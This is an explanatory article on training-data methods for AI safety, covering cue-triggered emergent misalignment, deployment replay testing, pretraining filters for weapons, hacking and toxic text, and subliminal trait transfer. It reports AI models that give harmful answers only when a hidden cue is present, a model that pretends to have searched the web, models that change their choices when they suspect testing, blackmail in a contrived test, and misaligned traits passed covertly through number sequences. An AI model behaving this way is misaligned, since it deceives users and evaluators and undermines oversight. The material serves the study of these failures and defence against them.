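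Epifano's own attempt at attribution failed. The best method predicted the effect of removing groups of examples well on the ten groups used to develop it (correlation 0.87), but not on 20 new random groups (−0.05). This doesn't necessarily contradict Paulo and colleagues, who compared the most and least influential examples. Random groups all contain similar amounts of bad advice, so there was little difference to predict. Also, 67 of the 71 misaligned answers that Epifano tried to trace were replies to the same question about gender roles.

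Having a language model read the examples and rate their harmfulness worked better than attribution and cost a few dollars. Correcting the 10% of examples that the model rated most harmful reduced the misalignment rate to 22.3%, compared with 25.1% for the 10% that attribution ranked highest.

### When deletion works

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* includes a test in which deleting training examples did remove emergent misalignment. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats, then used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

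| How the examples were chosen | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Approximate influence scores | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97% | 0% |

Deletion can work if it removes nearly all of the bad advice. That was easy here because half of the data was plainly bad and the rest was plainly ordinary.

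The same methods mostly failed on habits that a model picked up during fine-tuning on a broad mixture of data. The researchers studied seven, including telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained such wording, but removing the 10% that ranked highest for this habit didn't reduce it. Refusing harmful requests was the only habit that targeted removal clearly reduced more than random removal did. Training on programming problems alone produced most of the others, so the fine-tuning data may have brought out habits the model already had.

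Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* compared deleting training examples with replacing their answers, for two habits of Gemini models: doubting that the year was 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts with answers from another Gemini model. Dropping the 734 prompts that involved dates had almost no effect on the doubts about the year, but replacing their answers with ones from models without the habit removed the doubts. Likewise, dropping 540 role-play prompts had almost no effect on blackmail, but replacing their answers in the same way removed it.

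Correcting bad examples doesn't always work better than deleting them. Epifano points out that in Goodfire's preference data, switching the labels beat removing the pairs only at the largest of the three sizes tested. But the DeepMind researchers give a good reason why deletion often helps less than expected. Attribution usually estimates the effect of removing a few examples, and removing a few won't change a habit that any large enough part of the data can produce. Epifano argues that developers need to know which examples are most worth rewriting, and existing attribution methods don't measure that.

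## Testing in many contexts: harmful recipes that ordinary tests miss

Mixing good examples into bad fine-tuning data can reduce a model's rate of harmful answers to zero on the usual test questions, but the model may still give harmful answers when a question resembles the bad examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). It is a form of emergent misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains a cue.

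### Poisonous fish recipes

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. A fifth were for fish or seafood, and every one of these included something dangerous. The recipe for baked cod, for example, called for a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves, which are toxic. The other recipes were safe and contained no fish.

They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, each in an ordinary version and a version with a maritime setting, and collected 100 answers to each version. The ordinary questions drew no misaligned answers. In the maritime versions, 8.7% of answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user was choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner party. None of these users asked for a recipe, so the model had learned more than to add poison to fish recipes.

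Together, the three rates amount to about 14 bad answers out of 300, compared with none out of 300 for the ordinary versions. If the setting made no difference, each bad answer would be equally likely to come from either version, and the chance that all 14 came from the maritime version would be $1/2^{14}$, or 1 in 16,384. So the effect is very unlikely to be luck. The exact rates are less certain, because with 100 answers a measured 8.7% could reflect a true rate from about 4% to 16%.

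In this data, the recipes with fish are all poisonous and the rest are safe, so the safe recipes help the model link fish to poison. In the same way, polite chats that don't mention Christmas would help it link rudeness to Christmas. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that bad data shifts a model's behaviour both in general and in particular contexts, and that dilution mainly removes the general shift.

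The fine-tuned GPT-4o also did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. GPT-4.1, however, gave misaligned answers to some of the ordinary questions too, even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous, so an ordinary test had some chance of catching the problem.

### A change of format

The good and bad examples in the recipe data differed only in subject. In a second experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with good answers to ordinary chat requests, which look nothing like code. They used the usual eight test questions. As the cue, they told the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string, which is how programmers write text in Python code.

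The researchers also tried two other remedies. In one, they trained the model on insecure code and then on good chats. In the other, the users in the training data asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, which earlier work had found to prevent the harm. The cue for the second remedy was a note presenting the question as preparation for a class.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
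| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good chats with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Good chats with 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Good chats with 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Good chats with 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

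For GPT-4o, cutting the share of insecure code in the training data from 90% to 20% hardly changed how often the model gave harmful answers when the cue was present. A developer who tested only with ordinary questions would have thought both mixtures were safe.

The 10,000 good chats worked much better, but 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, compared with none from the original model. These answers all came from two of the eight questions. A tester who used the right cue but collected only 200 answers would have had a 44% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Dubiński and colleagues also cite an experiment at Anthropic in which safety training on chats removed misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks.

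Ordinary users can include these cues in a prompt by accident. After the researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open model, on good chats mixed with bad security advice, they got misaligned answers by adding "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner" to prompts. Beginners are the most likely to write this, and they are also less likely than other users to notice that the advice is bad.

### What a clean result proves

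Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$ each time. The chance of seeing none in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 800 answers, the limit is about 0.37%. But this applies only to prompts like those in the test, and the 800 answers came from just eight questions. Suppose those eight were a random sample of everything people ask, and 100 answers were enough to expose any question that causes trouble. Finding no trouble in eight questions would still leave a limit of

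$$1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.31$$

so up to 31% of all questions could be troublesome. Asking 800 different questions once each would give a much better estimate of the overall rate. Repeating one question is useful for finding a rare failure in a context the tester already suspects.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find harm that depends on a cue, as with Luda's insults to minorities. Suppose one message in 1,000 mentions the sea, and the model answers 5% of those harmfully. The overall rate is 0.005%, so a tester would need about 60,000 random messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. If every test message mentioned the sea, 59 would be enough. Until the problem is found, a chatbot that receives 10 million messages a day would give about 500 harmful answers a day.

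### One right answer and sixteen

Even without bad training data, a model can answer one version of a question well and fail on a slightly different one. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times.

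The strictest score estimates the chance that a model gets four tries at all four prompts right, or sixteen answers in a row. If $c_j$ of the six answers to prompt $j$ are correct, the family's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

where $\binom{c_j}{4}$ is the number of ways to choose four of the correct answers. Suppose a model gets three of the prompts right every time and slips once in six tries on the fourth. It has answered 23 of 24 correctly, or 96%. Its score for the family is only $5/15$, or one third.

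The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average on the strict score was 85.8%. If every answer had the same independent 3% chance of being wrong, the average would have been about 61%. The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular prompts. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failures had them on just one of the four prompts. In one family, 78 of the 108 answers to one prompt were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers in total for the other three. A test that uses only one prompt from each family could easily miss the one that causes failures.

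Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that some earlier model had failed, so their results exaggerate how often models get everyday questions wrong. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which has little to do with harmful advice. But their scoring method would suit a safety test, because a chatbot that gives a suicidal user one dangerous reply in sixteen is unsafe even if its average score is good.

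### Choosing the contexts

A tester can start with a question and change one thing at a time, as Dubiński and colleagues did with their maritime versions. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer to only one version, the change in that version is probably the cue. For a chatbot trained on the fish recipes, the versions might look like this.

| What changes | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | How can I earn some money this week? |
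| Topic | How can I earn some money this week at a fishing port? |
| Format | The same question, with the answer laid out as a recipe card |
| Language | The same question in Spanish |
| Length | Ten messages about a fishing holiday, then the same question |

Tests need to vary the type of task as well as the topic. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmful tutoring answers misbehaved more on tutoring prompts, whatever the topic, than models fine-tuned on harmful critiques. The topic made relatively little difference. It probably mattered so much in the fish experiment because it was the only thing that distinguished the good recipes from the bad ones.

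Tests need versions in each language because developers may get examples for different languages from different suppliers, and only one supplier's data may be bad. In June 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published RealityTest, a benchmark that covers five languages in both text and speech. It tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked in the ways real users ask. Tests also need conversations of different lengths because the cue may come many messages before the question. Dubiński and colleagues used single questions, so their results don't show how long a cue keeps its effect.

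The best source of cues is the training data. Li and colleagues found that questions closer to the bad examples, as measured inside the original model, got worse answers after fine-tuning. A tester can therefore rank thousands of prompts by closeness before training begins and test the closest ones first. The ranking is less useful for choosing how to word a question, because distance did not predict how paraphrasing the question or adding random tokens to it would change the answers.

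*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports one such matched test, on models that had learned harmful behaviour from data with a special instruction attached to every example. Each model answered the same eight questions with that instruction, without it, with paraphrases of it, and with generic instructions. These are the right contexts, but five answers per question gave only 40 answers per condition. Even if none were harmful, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful answers would be about 7%.

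### The endless number of contexts

Nobody can test every context, and the combinations multiply quickly. Ten topics, five answer formats, five languages and three conversation lengths make 750 combinations. Testing each one with 60 answers would take 45,000 answers, which a developer can generate and grade automatically. If none of the 60 answers for a combination were harmful, the true rate of harmful answers for that combination would probably be below 5%.

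The test is more sensitive to cues that work in every combination of format, language and length, because each topic appears in 4,500 of the 45,000 answers. If none of the answers about fish is harmful, the upper limit on how often fish triggers a harmful answer is about 0.07%, assuming it would work as a cue in every combination.

This approach also needs a reliable grader. When Li and colleagues compared a model's harmfulness scores with human scores for 200 answers, the correlation was only 0.60. If a grader wrongly flagged one good answer in 200, the full test would produce about 225 false alarms. Someone would therefore have to read the flagged answers and rerun those prompts.

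Dubiński and colleagues point out that a developer who doesn't know about the bad data is unlikely to guess the cue. But the developer can sort the fine-tuning examples by subject, format and supplier, then write test questions in the style of each group. In the recipe data, fish would be one of the groups, so it would be tested even if nobody suspected it. This is practical for thousands of fine-tuning examples, but much less so for trillions of tokens of web text.

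Tests in many contexts would still miss some cues. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that the model behaves normally without it. In one experiment, the training data led GPT-4.1 to say that its name was Hitler, and the added instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. After training, the models mostly stopped giving that name, but some gave it again when the researchers told them never to adopt unexpected characters. A tester would be more likely to use that instruction as a safeguard than to test it as a cue.

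Such cues may follow a pattern. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when the model's internal representations of them were closer to that of the training instruction. This measure predicted a prompt's effect better than comparing the texts did. A tester could use it to find prompts that look harmless to a reader but might bring the behaviour back.

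### Testing again after every change

New data can introduce a new cue, so a developer needs to rerun the whole set of tests after each change, even one that only adds good examples. In the experiments with insecure code, the average rate of misalignment when the cue was present rose with the share of bad data, but the rates for some individual questions peaked at a middling share and then fell. So if one mixture passes the tests, a mixture with less bad data may still fail them.

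Retraining on the same data can change the result too. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with the role-play instruction, changing only the random seed. When they later used the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. Developers should test the finished model that users will receive, because an earlier run may have behaved differently.

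Testers can compare versions of a chatbot by asking each one the same questions, and they can add new questions to cover faults that earlier tests left out. For example, OpenAI's release tests did not measure flattery in 2025. Comparing versions takes more answers than looking for a single failure. A tester needs about 2,300 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2%.

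### Replaying and watching real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests new models on real conversations, which contain cues that no tester would think of. The researchers take conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same checks on the new model's real conversations to see whether the earlier results predicted its behaviour.

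The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests used prompts that had caused trouble before. On the kinds of harmful content those tests covered, the replays were right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%.

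The predicted rates were less reliable. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. Replays are harder to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations, and its rate for replays was much closer to the rate for real conversations.

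Replays can't replace checks after release. The rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the system prompt. The study also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so it could have missed a cue found mainly in office documents.

Outsiders can try a weaker version of this test. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and 63.9% of the time they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more.

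A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks at Anthropic. Instead of waiting for a harmful answer, they calculated how probable the model considered a particular harmful text after each prompt. They found that the probability for the worst of $n$ prompts, $Q(n)$, roughly follows

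$$-\ln Q(n) = A\,n^{-b}$$

where $A$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the test results. Suppose $-\ln Q$ is 12 for the worst of 100 prompts and 6 for the worst of 1,000, so it halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 20 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 4.5 |

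A tester who collected one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably see nothing wrong, but the trend indicates a serious problem at a larger scale. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

The forecast assumes that users' prompts come from the same mixture as the test prompts. If none of those 900 prompts mentions fish, the fitted curve can't predict how the model will answer someone on a fishing boat.

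## Filtering harmful text, and what filters cannot see

Besides testing a finished chatbot, developers can filter harmful text out of its training data before pretraining starts, but experiments on filtering seem to conflict. In one, deleting documents about dangerous biology left the model with little knowledge of the subject. In another, the model complied with more harmful requests because everything that looked even slightly unsafe had been deleted.

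### From word lists to language models

The filter that needs the least computation searches for listed words. It can search billions of documents quickly, but it also flags harmless ones. The word "pathogen", for example, appears both in papers on making viruses more infectious and in advice on washing lettuce. A classifier that scores the whole document makes fewer such mistakes but needs more computation, and a large language model needs far more still. Developers can therefore run the methods in that order, using each one only on the documents that the previous one flagged.

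Suppose a million documents include 10,000 harmful ones (1%), and a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents. It removes 9,500 harmful documents and leaves 500. It also removes 9,900 harmless documents, slightly more than half of the total removed.

Suppose a stronger model reviews the flagged documents before the developer deletes them. It confirms 95% of the harmful ones and clears 90% of the harmless ones. This keeps 8,910 harmless documents, but it also clears 475 harmful ones, and the stronger model never examines the 500 harmful documents that the classifier missed. The recall of the whole process is the classifier's recall multiplied by the stronger model's, $0.95 \times 0.95$, or about 90%.

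A developer who cares more about recall can instead run two classifiers on every document and remove whatever either one flags. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Safety Pretraining* by taking the higher of two classifiers' scores. The table compares these designs using the invented example of a million documents.

| Filter | Harmful documents left in | Good documents thrown out |
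| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10,000 | 0 |
| One classifier | 500 | 9,900 |
| Classifier, then review by a stronger model | 975 | 990 |
| Two classifiers, either of which can reject | 25 | 19,700 |

The figure of 25 is right only if the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. In practice they would probably miss many of the same documents, such as those with coded or very polite wording, so more than 25 would get through.

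### Removing dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of filtering for dangerous knowledge. The researchers tried to keep a model from learning facts about viruses and laboratory methods that are harmless in themselves but close to what someone would need to make biological weapons.

A language model compiled the word list from 24,453 documents on these subjects. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training set. A small classifier examined the rest. Running it took about 0.8% of the computation needed to train the model.

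O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For their strictest version, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a final stage with more scientific text. Using the classifier in the final stage lowered the share removed there to 5%.

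A model can score above chance on the standard test of this knowledge without having it, because always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on this version. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

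Filtering also made it harder to restore the removed knowledge. Anyone who downloads a model's weights (its parameters) can fine-tune it, and a few hundred steps usually undo safety measures that a developer added after pretraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much training for an attacker who already has the computers and the skill. They think good training text would be harder to get, since the documents and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

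The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer, so a chatbot with web search could give dangerous information despite the filtering. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's internal processing of dangerous text, stopped the models from answering this way. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

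The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. This often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, possibly because the false documents taught them enough biological vocabulary to guess the answers. Adding false documents therefore seems a poor substitute for removing the harmful text.

A finer filter removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested this by filtering out medical content. The filtering cut the efficiency of learning medicine by a factor of 7,000 in a model with 1.8 billion parameters, and it worked better in larger models than in smaller ones. This is encouraging for removing dangerous subjects, but a general chatbot needs to know medicine. A model that has never read about drug interactions may still answer questions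 about them incorrectly.

### Smaller effects at Anthropic and Moonshot

Anthropic's researchers got a weaker result when they filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that a filtered model answered 30.8% of questions about such weapons correctly, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered one. Guessing would get 25%, so the share of the advantage over guessing that remained was

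$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.67$$

Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, but the fall was only 2.9 percentage points, and the model had learned little about the subject even without the filter. At the chosen threshold, the filter caused no significant loss in general knowledge, coding or prose. A stricter threshold was most likely to harm performance in chemistry and ordinary biology.

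Chen and colleagues considered several ways of finding the harmful documents. In one, they trained or prompted a "canary" model with harmful text and compared it with an ordinary model on each document $d$:

$$s(d) = L_{\text{ordinary}}(d) - L_{\text{canary}}(d)$$

Here $L$ is the average prediction error per token. A high score means that the canary predicts the document much more accurately, which suggests that the document resembles the harmful text. The method doesn't need a list of forbidden words, but running large models over every document takes a lot of compute.

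Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about what to flag, was the best classifier on test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. Models pretrained on data from this two-step filter scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models pretrained on unfiltered data.

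Sonnet had also written the test documents, and the researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from them. Another possible explanation is that Sonnet could only clear documents that the small model had flagged, in which case adding it would have let more harmful text through. Either way, a developer can't choose a filter by its test score alone, and has to train a model on the filtered text to see what the model learns.

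In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot applied the idea to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). At launch, the model was available only through Moonshot's own services, with the weights due for public download by 4 November.

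On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, and a version without the cuts solved 90.5%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts therefore prevented about a sixth of the possible gain, or 9.5 of 57 percentage points. Someone trying to break into computers could still do much more with the new model than with the old one, or could use a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7%.

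The effect was modest partly because Moonshot started filtering late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts couldn't undo anything K3 had already learned. Ordinary programming also teaches much of what a hacker needs, because a programmer who can find flaws to fix can often find flaws to exploit. Anthropic warns that some abilities with both good and bad uses may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

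K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. The model kept strong coding skills, but knowing how much the cuts weakened them, if at all, would require the uncut version's score on the same test.

### Toxic text that made correction easier

Insults and prejudice differ from weapons knowledge because a chatbot needs no special facts to call a user stupid. Removing all insults from the pretraining text may also leave the model less able to recognise them.

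Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by pretraining 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan text, which made up 0% to 25% of the total. They then tried to make each model less toxic and scored its output with Perspective API. The table gives toxicity scores (on a scale of 0 to 100) for prompts about minorities and other groups.

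| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means changing the model's activations as it generates text, much as Wang and colleagues did when they subtracted the "toxic persona" feature. Without any correction, training on 4chan text made the model more toxic. After every correction in the table, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it, although the difference was under two points for ordinary fine-tuning.

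Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores ideas. It has more ideas to represent than it has separate directions in its activations, so some of them overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for idea $i$, with length 1, they define its entanglement as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Suppose the directions for toxicity and medical vocabulary have a dot product of 0.8. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity then also pushes it 0.8 units away from medical vocabulary. If the dot product is 0.1, the side effect is only 0.1 units. In a toy network, an idea's direction overlapped less with other directions as the researchers added more examples of that idea. A simple classifier could also detect toxic text slightly more accurately from the activations of the large models trained on 4chan.

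Strong steering produced the best score in the table, 2.6, but it also raised that model's perplexity on ordinary web text from about 14 to 25, which means the model became much worse at predicting normal language. Weak steering is more useful because it brought the score down to 16.3 while leaving perplexity almost unchanged. That score was lower than the clean model's score with strong steering, but on a second set of prompts, the strongly steered clean model was less toxic than the weakly steered model.

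The researchers also attacked the models with prompts designed to get harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. With 200 prompts, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Steering helped most when toxic text made up about 10% of the training data, and helped less above that. That figure comes from tests on small models, with toxic text taken from an unusually abusive forum, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own figure by experiment.

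### Rephrasing instead of deleting

Maini and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of exposing a model to harmful text without training it on the abuse itself. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and had a language model rewrite those scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it. Pages scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons, and the researchers then turned these conversations into articles about why the behaviour was wrong.

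They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this text and then gave them all the same safety training. Right after this training, every model refused nearly all harmful requests. Differences appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, which have nothing to do with safety. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning.

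| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered web pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rephrased pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Articles about morality added as well | 20.0% |

Compared with no filtering, filtering alone made the model 5 points worse, and rephrasing made it 5 points better. The researchers think a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never read any.

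Their best result, 8.4%, also needed a special marker that they scattered through unsafe text during pretraining. As the model wrote an answer, the software repeatedly dropped the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Introducing the marker only during fine-tuning worked much less well, with about 30% of harmful requests succeeding.

This experiment is a harsh test of deletion because keeping only pages with a score of 0 removes mildly sensitive pages, which could include history lessons, along with the worst ones. Maini and colleagues didn't report what happens if a developer deletes only the pages with scores of 4 and 5, which is closer to what a sensible filter would do. The models that did best were also trained on many extra examples of good refusals, which a developer could add whether or not the original harmful pages stayed in.

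The improved models may be less robust than they look. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked several versions, the filtered models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. Prompts containing several examples of bad answers also succeeded against the filtered models.

### Facts and habits

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results. Precise knowledge, such as how to modify a virus, comes from a small number of documents, and a model can't work it out from the rest of the web, so deleting those documents can keep the model from learning it. Habits such as insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests don't require precise knowledge. A model can pick them up from scattered hints that no filter will remove completely, so it also needs training in how to behave.

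This is a hypothesis, and the experiments differ in other ways that could matter, including model size and how strictly each team filtered. But it fits the results from Anthropic and Moonshot fairly well. Hacking depends on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, so the removed documents were only one of several ways the model could learn hacking.

Keeping toxic text is a reasonable choice only if the developer will correct the model afterwards and control how people use it. Li and colleagues' models trained with toxic text were more toxic than those trained on clean text until someone steered or retrained them. A user who downloads such a model can switch the steering off. For an open model, that is a strong argument for removing or rephrasing the toxic text.

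The finding also applies to pretraining, where insults are part of a very large and varied body of text. It doesn't justify leaving insults in the conversations used for fine-tuning, where each reply is an example of what the chatbot should say. A fine-tuning set can still include an abusive message from a user, as long as the reply is good.

Outsiders usually can't tell which approach a commercial chatbot's developer took. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the big AI companies could afford this kind of filtering but were "incredibly secretive" about whether they did it. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the pretraining data for its open model.

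### Traits hidden in number sequences

All of these methods depend on the harm being in the text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass a trait to another model through text that has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. A researcher tells one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, then asks it to continue sequences of numbers. The teacher writes something like "845, 778, 982". The researcher fine-tunes a second model, the student, only on these sequences. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes replies, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

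In Cloud and colleagues' best-known example, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training on the numbers and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

Harmful traits spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues had a teacher model write number sequences after fine-tuning on insecure code had made it misaligned. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and trained a student model on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on a normal teacher's numbers, although a toxicity classifier would have found nothing to remove from either set.

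### Why the two models must start out the same

The trait passed between models that started from the same parameters, but generally not between unrelated ones. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student from Alibaba's Qwen family. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a message about owls that any model could learn.

A toy model shows what may be happening. Its two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both start at zero. The numbers it writes depend on $a + 2b$, and its preference for owls depends on $b$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its $b$ to 0.1. This raises $a + 2b$ to 0.2, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes.

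The student also starts with both parameters at zero, and it learns only to match the teacher's 0.2. Training changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output, so $b$ moves twice as far as $a$, and the student ends up with $a = 0.04$ and $b = 0.08$. This gives it four-fifths of the teacher's fondness for owls, although its training data contained only numbers. In an unrelated model, the parameters that affect number sequences might have nothing to do with owls, so copying the numbers would change something else.

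The same argument works with any number of parameters. Let $\delta$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the shared starting model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If training reduces the squared difference, one step of size $\eta$ moves the student's parameters by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. The part of this movement in the teacher's direction is

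$$\delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top} J\,\delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A square can't be negative, so a small step never moves the student against the teacher's change, whatever the training prompts are about. If the student started from different parameters, it would have a different $J$, and the guarantee would not hold.

Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for one small training step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many. The proof also assumes that someone changed the teacher's parameters. A teacher that was only given an instruction to love cats has the same parameters as the student, so the proof doesn't directly explain that version of the experiment.

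### How robust the effect is

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found it in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. They traced most of the effect to a few tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts usually did too. Accidental transfer therefore seems less likely when data goes through several rounds of editing.

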